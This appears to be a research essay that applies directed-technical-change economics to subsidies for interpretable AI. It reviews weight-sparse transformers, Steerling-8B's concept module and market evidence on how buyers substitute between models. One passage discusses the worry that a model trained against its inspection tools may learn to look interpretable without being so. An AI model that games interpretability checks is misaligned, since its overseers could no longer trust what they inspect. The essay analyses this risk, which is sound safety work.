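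A single country may face this problem even if it can redirect all its own researchers. *The Unilateral Implementation of a Sustainable Growth Path with Directed Technical Change* (van den Bijgaart, 2017) models a group of countries that adopts climate policy while others do not. If the others drive world innovation, the group must redirect those countries' research too, by shifting clean production to them. The calibration suggests that the United States or the European Union alone is too small to do this, but that the industrialized countries that signed the Kyoto Protocol are together large enough. A national subsidy for interpretable AI could fail in the same way if most work on opaque models went on abroad.

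### The cost of delay

The longer the subsidy is delayed, the larger it must be and the longer it must last. If only opaque models improve for ten years, a gap of 2 grows to 2.44. The initial reward then has to be 3.3 times its unsubsidized level instead of 2.5 times if ε is 3, and 210 times instead of 64 times if ε is 10.

The subsidy also has to last ten years longer, because closing the extra gap takes as long as opening it did. Since the subsidy starts ten years later too, interpretable research becomes self-sustaining twenty years later. Each year of waiting delays that point by two years, as long as both directions would improve at the same speed if everyone worked on them.

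Acemoglu and colleagues also measure a cost to the whole economy. While researchers improve the weaker technology, the one that people mostly use does not get better, and output grows slowly. Equation 20 counts the periods, T, that the economy needs to reach the output it would have reached in a single period without the policy:

T = ln[((1 + γηₒ)^k − 1) × (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^k + 1] / (k × ln(1 + γηᵢ))

The paper rounds T up to a whole number. With five-year periods and a gap of 2, five years' worth of ordinary growth takes 15 years when ε is 3 and 35 years when ε is 10. With a gap of 10, it takes 55 years and 115 years, respectively.

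According to the paper's Corollary 1, T never falls as the gap or ε increases, and a larger gap adds more to T when ε is high. Users of close substitutes rely almost entirely on the better one, so improving the other does little for them until it has nearly caught up. Delay is therefore most harmful when the two are close substitutes, which is also when tipping works best.

In AI, the subsidy would probably slow growth less, because the large laboratories would keep improving opaque models. Those improvements would also make it harder for interpretable models to catch up quickly, so the subsidy would have to last longer.

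### The policies simulated in the 2012 paper

Acemoglu and colleagues also calculate the best combination of research subsidy and carbon tax for energy. They use ε values of 3 and 10 and discount future welfare at 0.1% or 1.5% a year. The lower rate gives people far in the future almost as much weight as people today.

In three of the four cases, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately. In the fourth, with ε at 3 and the higher discount rate, the switch comes around year 50. Production changes more slowly than research. With ε at 10, clean inputs make up 90% of the total after 30 years, but with ε at 3 and the low discount rate, reaching that share takes more than a century, even though research switches at once.

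The best subsidy is smaller and shorter when ε is 10 because the paper infers the starting gap from energy production, and the same production figures imply a smaller gap when the two are close substitutes. This smaller gap reconciles the result with the table of required rates.

The paper expresses the cost of delay as an equivalent cut in everyone's consumption, compared with acting immediately.

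| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

A ten-year delay costs between 0.04% and 8.5% of consumption, depending on two numbers that economists dispute. These figures include climate damage, so they don't carry over to AI. Delay costs more when the technologies are closer substitutes, and that pattern does carry over.

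Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change: Comment*, argue that the simulations use unrealistic values for substitution and for the absorption of carbon. They also argue that the numerical results do not support the claim that ambitious climate policy can be achieved with little or no loss of long-run growth. These objections concern the values used for energy and leave the formulas for q and D intact, but anyone applying the formulas to AI has to estimate ε and the gap from evidence about AI.

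### A model estimated on US energy firms

Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Clean Technology*, built a more detailed model and estimated it with data on 1,576 innovative US energy firms from 1975 to 2004. The model has many separate products instead of one clean and one dirty input. Each product can use a clean or a dirty technology, and producers choose whichever is cheaper after tax. Most innovations improve a technology by one step, which raises its productivity by 6.3%. About 4% are breakthroughs, which let a lagging technology jump past the leading one for that product.

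The gap varies widely across products. The firms' patents suggest that clean technology was ahead in 9% of products. In most of the rest, dirty technology led by only a few steps, but in 11% it led by at least 20 steps, and in 2% by at least 50. A 20-step lead makes dirty technology about 3.4 times as productive as clean technology, and a 50-step lead makes it about 21 times as productive.

A subsidy therefore doesn't have to make clean technology match dirty technology everywhere before inventors can profit from it. As clean researchers catch up in the easier products, they have more profitable opportunities, and clean research gradually becomes able to support itself. AI may resemble this model more than the 2012 one, since interpretable models already do as well as opaque ones on some kinds of data. If so, a funder might start with the tasks where the performance gap is smallest. But catching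 up is slow, and without any policy, clean research in the model soon falls to almost nothing.

In Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues' model, the best policy starts with a very high research subsidy, which falls as clean research becomes profitable. The carbon tax starts low, rises to almost 90% around year 130, and returns to zero by about year 180.

| Policy | Welfare cost, as a permanent cut in consumption |
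|---|---|
| Best policy, started 50 years late | 1.7% |
| Carbon tax only, rising above 300% | 1.9% |
| Constant 63% research subsidy and 13% carbon tax | 1% |
| 43% research subsidy and no carbon tax | Close to 100% |
| 43% research subsidy and 23% carbon tax | 1.2% |

The subsidies here are shares of research cost. The 43% rate is an estimate of actual US support. The federal government funded 49% of research spending at clean firms in the sample and 11% at dirty firms, so clean firms paid 57 cents for research that cost a dirty firm a dollar. The subsidy alone was not enough to redirect research, and the warming that followed caused the very large welfare loss. The same subsidy combined with a moderate carbon tax produced a rapid switch to clean technology.

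For AI, the useful part of this result is that the outcome changes sharply around the required subsidy level. A subsidy somewhat below that level can support clean research for decades without changing the long-run direction of research. For comparison, the constant 63% subsidy is equivalent to multiplying the reward by 2.7. That is close to what the 2012 formula requires for a gap of 2 with ε at 3, although the models differ too much for the match to mean much.

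In this model, a 50-year delay widens the gap so much that a rapid switch is no longer worth its cost, so the best policy is gentler and the transition takes about 300 years. If climate damage is five times the baseline estimate, the best response to delay is more aggressive, and the cost rises from 1.7% to about 12.5%. Whether a late start calls for a larger or smaller effort therefore depends on how harmful the leading technology is, and there is no agreed estimate of the harm from opaque AI models.

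The model makes two assumptions that favor the subsidy. The first is that governments waste an amount equal to only 10% of what they spend on research subsidies. The paper supports this figure with the example of Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving about $500 million in federal support. Doubling the waste to 20% barely changes the best policy, but waste could be much higher for interpretable AI, where a funder may struggle to tell an interpretable system from one that only appears interpretable. The second assumption is that the government can commit to its policy for centuries. Firms in the model look ahead, so they would invest less in clean research if they doubted that support would last.

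### Why both papers add a tax on the rival

A large enough subsidy can redirect research by itself. Both papers still combine it with a carbon tax to reduce pollution from the dirty technology that people keep using while the clean one catches up.

A carbon tax alone could both cut emissions and redirect research, since it shrinks the market for dirty inventions. But it would have to be high from the start, when the clean alternative is still poor, and users would bear the cost. In one of the 2012 simulations, with ε at 10 and the higher discount rate, the initial tax has to be 40 times as high without a research subsidy as with one.

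Relying on the tax alone may be less wasteful than the 2012 paper reports. The paper's worst-case welfare loss is 3.15%, but Wiskich attributes that figure to an apparent programming error and corrects it to 1.78%. The paper also assumed that policy in the tax-only cases must be strong enough to attract a lone scientist. Under the weakest assumption, the loss when ε is 10 falls to between 0.2% and 0.4%.

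The length of patents matters too. Greaker and Heggedal (2012), in *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change*, replaced the model's one-period patents with long-lived ones and found the research subsidy far less important relative to the tax, as one would expect if inventors can hold a clean patent until its market has grown. Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl (2018), in *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change*, used a model in which research has diminishing returns and future carbon taxes affect research today. Their results still support the subsidy, suggesting that governments should give priority to clean research.

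The tax also reduces the subsidy a funder has to pay. The 2012 paper's equation A.17 shows that a tax at rate τ on the rival divides the required factor by (1 + τ)^ε:

1 + q ≈ (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^k / (1 + τ)^ε

For a gap of 2, a 20% tax lowers the factor from 2.5 to about 1.5 when ε is 3, and from 64 to about 10 when ε is 10. The tax has more effect when the products are closer substitutes because users leave the taxed one more readily. A tax of 36% at ε = 3, or 52% at ε = 10, would remove the need for any subsidy. With a gap of 10, the tax would have to be about 180% at ε = 3 or about 300% at ε = 10.

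Opaque models have no obvious tax base, but other policies could have a similar effect. If liability rules made an opaque model 20% more expensive for a hospital to use than an interpretable one, researchers' incentives would change much as they would under a 20% tax. A philanthropist cannot impose such rules, so without a government's help, the subsidy would have to cover the full difference in reward for as long as opaque models stayed ahead.

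## How far interpretable models lag behind opaque ones

The formulas for a subsidy's rate and length both start from the productivity gap. For interpretable AI, that gap depends on how much of a model people have to be able to read. If they want to follow a calculation connection by connection, the model may need hundreds of times more compute than an opaque one. If they only want to know which topics influenced an answer, a few times more may be enough, though there is little evidence for that. On some kinds of data, a fully readable model is as accurate as an opaque one.

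### Following every connection

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the standard networks for language, with nearly all the weights held at zero. A unit with so few connections can't easily take part in superposition, and a person has far fewer connections to trace than in an ordinary, dense transformer.

Training starts with a dense network. After every step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The models are small, most with eight layers, and they learned from Python code written by other OpenAI models.

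To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. For each task, the team used a search procedure to look for the smallest circuit, meaning a part of the network that can do the task while every other unit is frozen at its average activity. At the same loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

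The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information from earlier to later text, finds the opening mark and carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

A circuit this clear can reveal faults. The circuit for nested lists computes nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

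These are favorable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day studying each by hand. In harder tasks, concepts still spread over several units. The main parts of the list circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without already knowing the task.

### Why weight-sparse models cost so much

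Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Hardware is part of the reason. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers do about 989 trillion operations a second, and everything else on the chip does about 60 trillion. The fast units are poorly suited to irregularly scattered nonzero weights, and a sparse model that uses the slow ones must do about 16 times fewer operations than a dense model to finish in the same time.

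Purpose-built chips would help, but the paper concludes that sparse models of this kind still could not match dense ones in hardware efficiency, because wiring that can carry any weight to any place takes up room that a dense design uses for arithmetic. Other waste looks easier to fix. Many neurons die during training and contribute nothing, and the training procedure computes updates even for weights it is about to set to zero.

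Even with those improvements, Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They hope instead to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to use sparse models to help understand dense ones, for example by training "bridges" between the two.

More compute can narrow the gap, but sometimes makes the model less interpretable. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both performance and interpretability. But the team struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Developers could therefore narrow the performance gap by giving up some of the interpretability that a subsidy was meant to buy.

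### Naming the topics behind an output

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B asks for much less. Most of it is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. Just before the output, a concept module splits the model's internal state, h, into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named part draws on 33,732 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", which an automated system labeled in the training text. The unnamed part draws on another 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever remains. The final step from h to the score of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is linear, so every score is exactly the sum of contributions from these parts. After the last phase of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

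In the June 2026 technical report, Madsen and colleagues show the model answering a user who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The largest contributions to one passage of the answer come from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". A reader can see from this what the passage draws on, but not how the layers below produced the advice. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

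By Guide Labs' measure, concepts account for about 88% of the size of the output scores, and the residual accounts for the rest. The 88% includes unnamed concepts, so labeled concepts account for less than that.

Guide Labs also tried removing the residual, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this made loss clearly higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings, leveled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual erased nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because of these results and because they did not know how the penalty would grow with scale.

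### What the benchmark scores can show

Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 320 A100 GPUs for about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 GPU-hours. That total excludes a further training phase on 150 billion tokens and the labeling of a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. The model averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from the scores in the report and excludes GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

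| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of these models on average and beats those with comparable budgets. The second claim holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not for LLaDA, which scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also the model most similar to Steerling-8B, because both are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right.

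Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, and without that benchmark it trails all six opaque models. It scored 14.0 on GSM8K after pretraining, close to LLaMA2's 13.1, and reached 44.4 after a further training phase that included a lot of math.

None of this isolates how much interpretability lowers performance. LLaMA3 used about eight times as much compute as LLaDA and scored slightly lower, so differences in data and training method can outweigh large differences in compute. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses also have nothing to do with concepts. During pretraining, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter, which Guide Labs blames on a badly chosen masking schedule. A clean test would compare an interpretable model with an opaque one that has the same size, data and training method, but Guide Labs trained no such opaque model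 at 8 billion parameters.

### Is the cost really fixed?

Guide Labs did train smaller models in matched pairs of families, one family with the concept module and one without. One pair writes from left to right, as most language models do, and the other uses diffusion. Madsen and colleagues conclude from these runs that the penalty for interpretability is small and stays constant as models grow.

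The opaque models used between 6×10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations and the interpretable ones between 10¹⁹ and about 3×10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap only from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. The report describes the full range as three orders of magnitude, but all the runs together span about 1.7. Steerling-8B used 7.6×10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest interpretable model in the comparison.

Even within that range, the gap between the fitted curves varies. Guide Labs fitted each family's loss as a power of compute, where a more negative exponent means faster improvement. It also estimated a floor, the loss a model would approach with unlimited compute.

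| Family | Exponent, opaque | Exponent, interpretable | Floor, opaque | Floor, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues warn that the steeper slope for interpretable models partly reflects a bias. Taken literally, it means that these models improve faster with size and would eventually overtake opaque ones, rather than trail by a fixed offset. But every interpretable model carries the same library of concepts, which makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest interpretable models therefore do worse than they should, which makes improvement with size look too fast. Without the bias, the interpretable slope could be steeper than the opaque one, equal to it or shallower.

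The loss floors are another reason for doubt. A loss floor mostly reflects how unpredictable text is, and adding a concept module should not make text more predictable. The floor nevertheless drops by about 0.7 in both pairs, which suggests that the runs were too small to locate it. If so, they are also too small to determine the long-run gap.

The report's best evidence is its forecast for Steerling-8B. A curve fitted only to the small interpretable models predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good result for a 250-fold extrapolation, and it suggests that developers can plan interpretable models in advance. But it is weak evidence about how far interpretable models lag behind opaque ones, because there is no opaque model to compare with and the error of 0.11 could be larger than the gap itself.

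The paired runs also leave out one possible performance loss. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because the model learns to treat a masked position as "no information here", which makes it easier to trace which input words mattered. If diffusion performs worse than generating text from left to right, that loss is part of the gap between interpretable and opaque models, but the diffusion comparison doesn't measure it because both models use diffusion.

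It is also unsettled whether interpretability keeps pace as models grow. All four of Guide Labs' interpretability measures improved with compute across the small models, though the fits explain only 50% to 73% of the variation. During the long Steerling-8B run, the named and unnamed concepts increasingly overlapped in the final third of pretraining. Later changes to the training reduced the overlap by 19%.

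### Are the named concepts the causes?

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, written before the technical report appeared, raised a different objection, that a model trained to match concept labels may learn to look interpretable while the labeled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls such training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it.

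The strongest form of the objection is wrong because the score is a sum that includes each concept's contribution, so changing a contribution changes the score. Guide Labs also tested whether pushing the model's internal state towards a concept made the concept appear in the text. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept's presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07 in the pretrained model, and to 1.25 after training that taught the model to respond. Before that training, about a third of concepts never became active however hard Guide Labs pushed, which Guide Labs associates with less frequent concepts.

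Weaker forms of the objection still hold. One is that a label can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand what drove the output. Guide Labs guards against this by feeding the model the correct labels during much of training, but phases this out by the end so that the model can work without them.

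The concepts also come very late in the calculation. Because the residual absorbs whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to exactly the state the transformer had already computed. The concept module may therefore accurately break down a result computed in the layers below without showing how they computed it. Intervening on a concept proves that it can change the text, but not that it caused the text in an ordinary run.

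A cheaper method may be enough for a publisher who wants to keep a topic out of a model's answers, but a safety inspector who suspects deception would learn more from a circuit, which costs at least a hundred times as much.

### Why a constant offset is a growing compute multiple

Suppose that Guide Labs is right and the offset in loss is constant. The extra compute would still grow, because each further reduction in loss costs more than the one before. Write the two losses as

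opaque loss = floor + a/Cᵇ

interpretable loss = floor + offset + a/Cᵇ

where C is training compute, a is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Let R stand for the interpretable model's value of a/Cᵇ, the part of its loss that more compute could still remove. An opaque model has the same total loss when its own removable part is R + offset, and it gets there with less compute. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is

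compute multiple = ((R + offset)/R)^(1/b)

The values below assume an exponent of 0.15 and an offset of 0.05. They are illustrations, not measurements of Steerling-8B.

| Removable loss left in the interpretable model | Its training compute, relative to the first row | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | about 100 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | about 10,000 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | 15 |

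The multiple grows slowly at first, only tripling as compute rises 10,000-fold between the first row and the third. But once an opaque model is within 0.05 of the floor, no amount of compute would let the interpretable model match it. The multiple would stay constant only if the offset shrank in proportion to the removable loss.

The multiple in the third row depends heavily on the size of the offset. If the offset were 0.11, the same as the error in Guide Labs' forecast, the multiple would be about 19 instead of 4.4.

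This calculation also depends on loss having a floor. Guide Labs plots its results on logarithmic axes, where parallel lines mean a constant ratio between two losses. If loss followed a simple power law all the way to zero, a constant ratio would mean that the model with the higher loss always needed the same multiple of compute to catch up. With an exponent of 0.06, for example, a model with 5% higher loss would need about 2.3 times the compute at any scale. Steerling-8B is evidence against a curve without a floor, because that curve predicted a loss of 2.25 for it and was off by 0.47, about four times the error of the curve with a floor.

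### Designs that ask for less, or remain unproven

Attention-sparse training aims to remove as many attention links as possible without making the model worse, so that each head attends to only a few earlier tokens. Barez and colleagues describe two versions. SPARTAN, which learns how objects in a scene behave, removes links while constraining its loss to equal a dense model's. A second group adapted the method to a pretrained language model, and its performance stayed close to the original's.

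The compute multiple here is therefore near 1, excluding the extra training. People can see where the model gets its information, but its calculations with that information remain as dense as before. Many of the original attention links were apparently redundant, which would explain why removing them did so little harm.

An earlier design, SoLU, changed the function that sets how strongly a neuron responds, to make each neuron represent fewer concepts. Individual neurons became easier to interpret, but according to Barez and colleagues, a later normalization step still let mixed signals through, so some of the superposition moved elsewhere.

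Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are a more radical change. They replace the single number on each connection of an ordinary network with a learnable curve, and each unit adds up its incoming curves, much as a generalized additive model does. Researchers can plot the curves and have used them to rediscover known equations in physics. These networks currently cost more to train than standard ones, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language models, so how far they lag behind standard networks on language tasks is unknown.

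### Where the gap is zero

Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. In the interview with Scallan, she extends the claim about loans and criminal risk to many health care problems, and says the pattern is obvious even in standard machine learning benchmark data sets. Much of this data is tabular, with a row for each person or case and a column for each measurement.

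Rudin and collaborators proved the result about noisy data mathematically, under very general conditions, after their experiments failed to persuade people. The proof relies on the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that fit a data set about equally well. When that set is large, it often contains simple models, and a developer can pick one without losing accuracy.

Madsen and colleagues use the same fact to argue against post-hoc interpretability, because a correct explanation of one model in the set may be false of another that is just as accurate. They therefore fix the list of concepts before training, so that every model they train has to be explained in the same terms.

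Rudin's result doesn't carry over easily to large language models, because it depends on noisy data. Language models learn from more than a trillion tokens, and their loss keeps falling as they get larger, so their data evidently support a more complicated model. The gap can therefore be zero in credit scoring and a hundredfold in writing Python.

The two cases call for different policies. If simple models already match opaque ones in credit scoring, research has no performance gap to close, and lenders who still buy opaque models must have other reasons. Training for lenders, procurement rules or regulation might change their choice more cheaply than a research subsidy would.

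### From compute to the productivity gap

The economic model has no compute in it, so a compute multiple has to become a difference in cost first. Let P be the cost of getting a piece of work done with an interpretable model, divided by the cost of getting equally good work from an opaque one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' 2012 model, a more productive input is cheaper by a definite amount, and working backwards from price gives

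productivity gap = P^(1/(1−α))

At the paper's value of α, one third, the gap is P^1.5, so an interpretable model that costs twice as much (P = 2) has a gap of about 2.8. Substituting the gap into the equation for research rewards eliminates the uncertain α and shows that opaque research earns about P^(ε−1) times as much as interpretable research. Estimates of cost are therefore more useful to a funder than estimates of productivity.

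An inference penalty, the extra compute for running the model, raises the cost of every use. A training penalty is a fixed cost that the developer can spread over all the model's users. If compute is the only cost, and f is training's share of the opaque model's lifetime cost, then

P = f × training multiple + (1 − f) × running multiple

The examples below set f at 10%, which is another illustrative value.

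| Case | P | Productivity gap (α = 1/3) | Reward to opaque research, relative to interpretable (ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model matches opaque one on tabular data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training costs 4.4 times as much, running costs the same | 1.34 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Training costs 4.4 times as much, running costs 2.1 times as much | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Weight-sparse model, 100 times as much for both | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
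| Weight-sparse model, 1,000 times as much for both | 1,000 | about 32,000 | 1 million |

The third row is probably more realistic for a model like Steerling-8B than the second. The concept module adds little to the cost of running the model. But a developer who scales up to make up for the offset normally puts part of the extra compute into a larger model, which costs more each time somebody uses it. In Guide Labs' fit for interpretable diffusion models, the best model size grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so 4.4 times the compute means about 2.1 times the size. A developer who expected heavy use could keep the model small and train it for longer, which would shift some of the penalty from running the model back to training it.

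Customers also pay for non-compute costs such as staff, software and sales, which shrink the ratio. If compute were a tenth of the total cost, a hundredfold compute penalty would make P about 11 and the productivity gap about 36. That gap is still far too wide for an ordinary subsidy to close.

A fourfold training cost would be fairly easy to spread across a general assistant's hundreds of millions of users. It would be harder to spread for a specialized model used by a few hospitals, because training would make up much more of its lifetime cost. At a training share of 50%, P in the second row would rise from 1.34 to 2.7. Some of the customers with the strongest reasons to want an interpretable model would therefore face the largest price difference.

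These conversions assume that two models with the same loss are equally useful. This is only roughly true, because models with similar losses can differ in mathematics or coding, as Steerling-8B did before and after its extra training. The conversions also assume that a customer can always make up for lower quality by buying more compute, which is false if no interpretable model can do the task at any price.

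Extra compute also makes research more expensive. Suppose that half of a research budget is spent on compute and that each interpretable experiment needs 4.4 times as much compute as an opaque one. The same budget pays for only about 37% as many experiments. If that lowers research productivity in proportion, the threshold formula implies that, with ε at 3, interpretable models would have to be about 2.1 times as productive as opaque ones before research on them could continue without a subsidy.

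## Whether users treat the two kinds of model as substitutes

A cost difference redirects research only if customers respond to it, and ε measures how strongly they do. The calculations so far use values of 3 and 10, taken from work on energy. Nobody appears to have measured ε between interpretable and opaque AI models, and doing so would be hard because so few interpretable language models are on sale. The nearest evidence comes from customers switching among opaque models. It shows a weak response to price from day to day and a much stronger response to quality over months.

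### How customers respond to price

Most of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of language models through one connection. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that their OpenRouter data cover just under 1% of the market for running language models. Fradkin (2025) points out in *Demand for LLMs* that the data are also skewed towards programming and role-play and leave out people who use ChatGPT directly.

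The simplest approach is to compare each model's price with its usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found almost no relationship between the two. But better models cost more and attract more customers, which hides much of the effect of price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at different prices.

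| What the estimate compares | Extra use when the price is 10% lower |
|---|---|
| Different models (*State of AI*) | 0.5–0.7% |
| Models and hosts, ignoring differences in model quality (Demirer and colleagues) | about 5.5% |
| Hosts of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | about 10.8% |
| The same, also allowing for lasting differences between hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | about 11.1% |

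The estimate in the last row captures responses to price changes from one day to the next, so it shouldn't be read as an ε of 1.1. Few firms rearrange their software that fast. Two hosts of one model sell nearly the same thing, so in the long run customers ought to switch between them far more readily than the estimate suggests. Some of the response also isn't a customer's decision, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly on price. Demirer and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and say that firms may take longer to adjust.

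The 2012 model of clean and dirty energy also gives reason to doubt such a low value. Suppose an interpretable model costs 100 times as much as an equally good opaque one. If ε were 1.1 and customers had no other reason to prefer either kind, they would still spend 39% of their model budget on interpretable models. They actually spend far less, so either ε is well above 1.1 or most customers see little use for interpretable models.

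How quickly customers abandon old models is better evidence about the long run. In December 2025, ten models accounted for about 60% of use on OpenRouter, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year. The economic model treats a better product at the same price as equivalent to a cheaper one, so this turnover suggests a long-run ε well above 1, though nobody has estimated ε from it.

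Customers switch more readily between some models than others. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival companies' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, became very popular without visibly displacing any other model. By analogy, if a leading laboratory made the next version of a popular model interpretable, its customers might switch to it within weeks. A newcomer with an equally good interpretable model might attract new uses without reducing use of opaque models. The effective ε may therefore depend on who sells the interpretable model.

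### Why matching the benchmarks may not be enough

Open-weight models offer a rough test of what happens when a different kind of model catches up. Like interpretable models, they give customers something besides capability, namely control over the model. Demirer and colleagues find them roughly 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet their share of OpenRouter traffic peaked at about 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December.

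Nagle and Yue report that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average, at six times the price of open models, which gives them about 96% of revenue. We can't infer the elasticity of substitution, ε, from these figures, because different values fit them equally well. Customers behave as if a token from a closed model were worth 29 tokens from an open one if ε is 3, or about 8.5 if ε is 10.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that customers value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support. An interpretable model could match its rivals on every benchmark and still be less attractive to customers for the same reasons. In that case, a funder who ended the subsidy once the model matched its rivals on benchmarks would have ended it too early.

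Most customers don't buy the most capable model. On an index where the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, 90% of tokens came from models at about 0.6 or below. The models used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. An interpretable model could therefore be less capable than the best models and still be good enough for a lot of paying work.

It is less clear that customers would pay extra for explanations. Legal users, who might be expected to want them, paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens on OpenRouter, while users doing search engine optimization paid $1.40. This is weak evidence, because large law firms may well buy their AI elsewhere.

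### Two kinds of buyer

A software team that uses a model to write code, and tests the code by running it, cares mainly about the cost of working code. For this team, the two kinds of model are almost perfect substitutes. It will not buy interpretable models while they cost more for the same result, but may switch to them entirely once they cost less.

A hospital may accept a price difference that would rule out the interpretable model for the software team, because it also pays for somebody to check the answers. Suppose an opaque model costs $1 per case, an interpretable model costs $2.30, and a clinician spends $20 worth of time checking the opaque model's advice. The hospital should choose the interpretable model if its readable reasoning saves more than 6.5% of that time, which would cover the extra $1.30.

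In a market with both kinds of buyer, ε varies with the relative price of the models rather than staying constant, as the 2012 model assumes. While interpretable models cost twice as much, cutting their price by 10% attracts almost no new buyers, because the hospitals have already bought them and the price is still too high for the software teams. Near equal cost, the same cut could lead most of the market to switch. A low estimate of ε today would therefore be a poor guide to how buyers would respond near equal cost. A subsidy that closed half the gap might also produce little visible response from customers, and so look like a failure, shortly before it began to work.

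Buyers like the hospital are unlikely to tip the whole field alone. If they account for 10% of spending and all choose interpretable models, research on opaque models still earns nine times as much in total. Their spending could support a specialist branch of research, particularly if its methods improved medical models more than coding models.

### When customers reward a safer model

Even a buyer who suffers from a model's mistakes may not pay its developer enough to prevent them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Bad advice from the chatbot costs the agency money or reputation, and safety training makes such accidents rarer. A firm's cost per unit of output is

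c = a + b/nᵝ

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how much the firm loses from a poorly trained model, and β is how quickly training helps. The remaining cost, a, is what the firm would pay with a perfectly trained model.

Both the developer and the firms can pay for this training. Left to itself, a firm trains up to

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A measures how much a rise in costs hurts its profits and λ is the price of a unit of training. Firms therefore pay for safety when accidents are expensive to them, when their market is large and when training is cheap. Competition generally pushes them to spend more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals.

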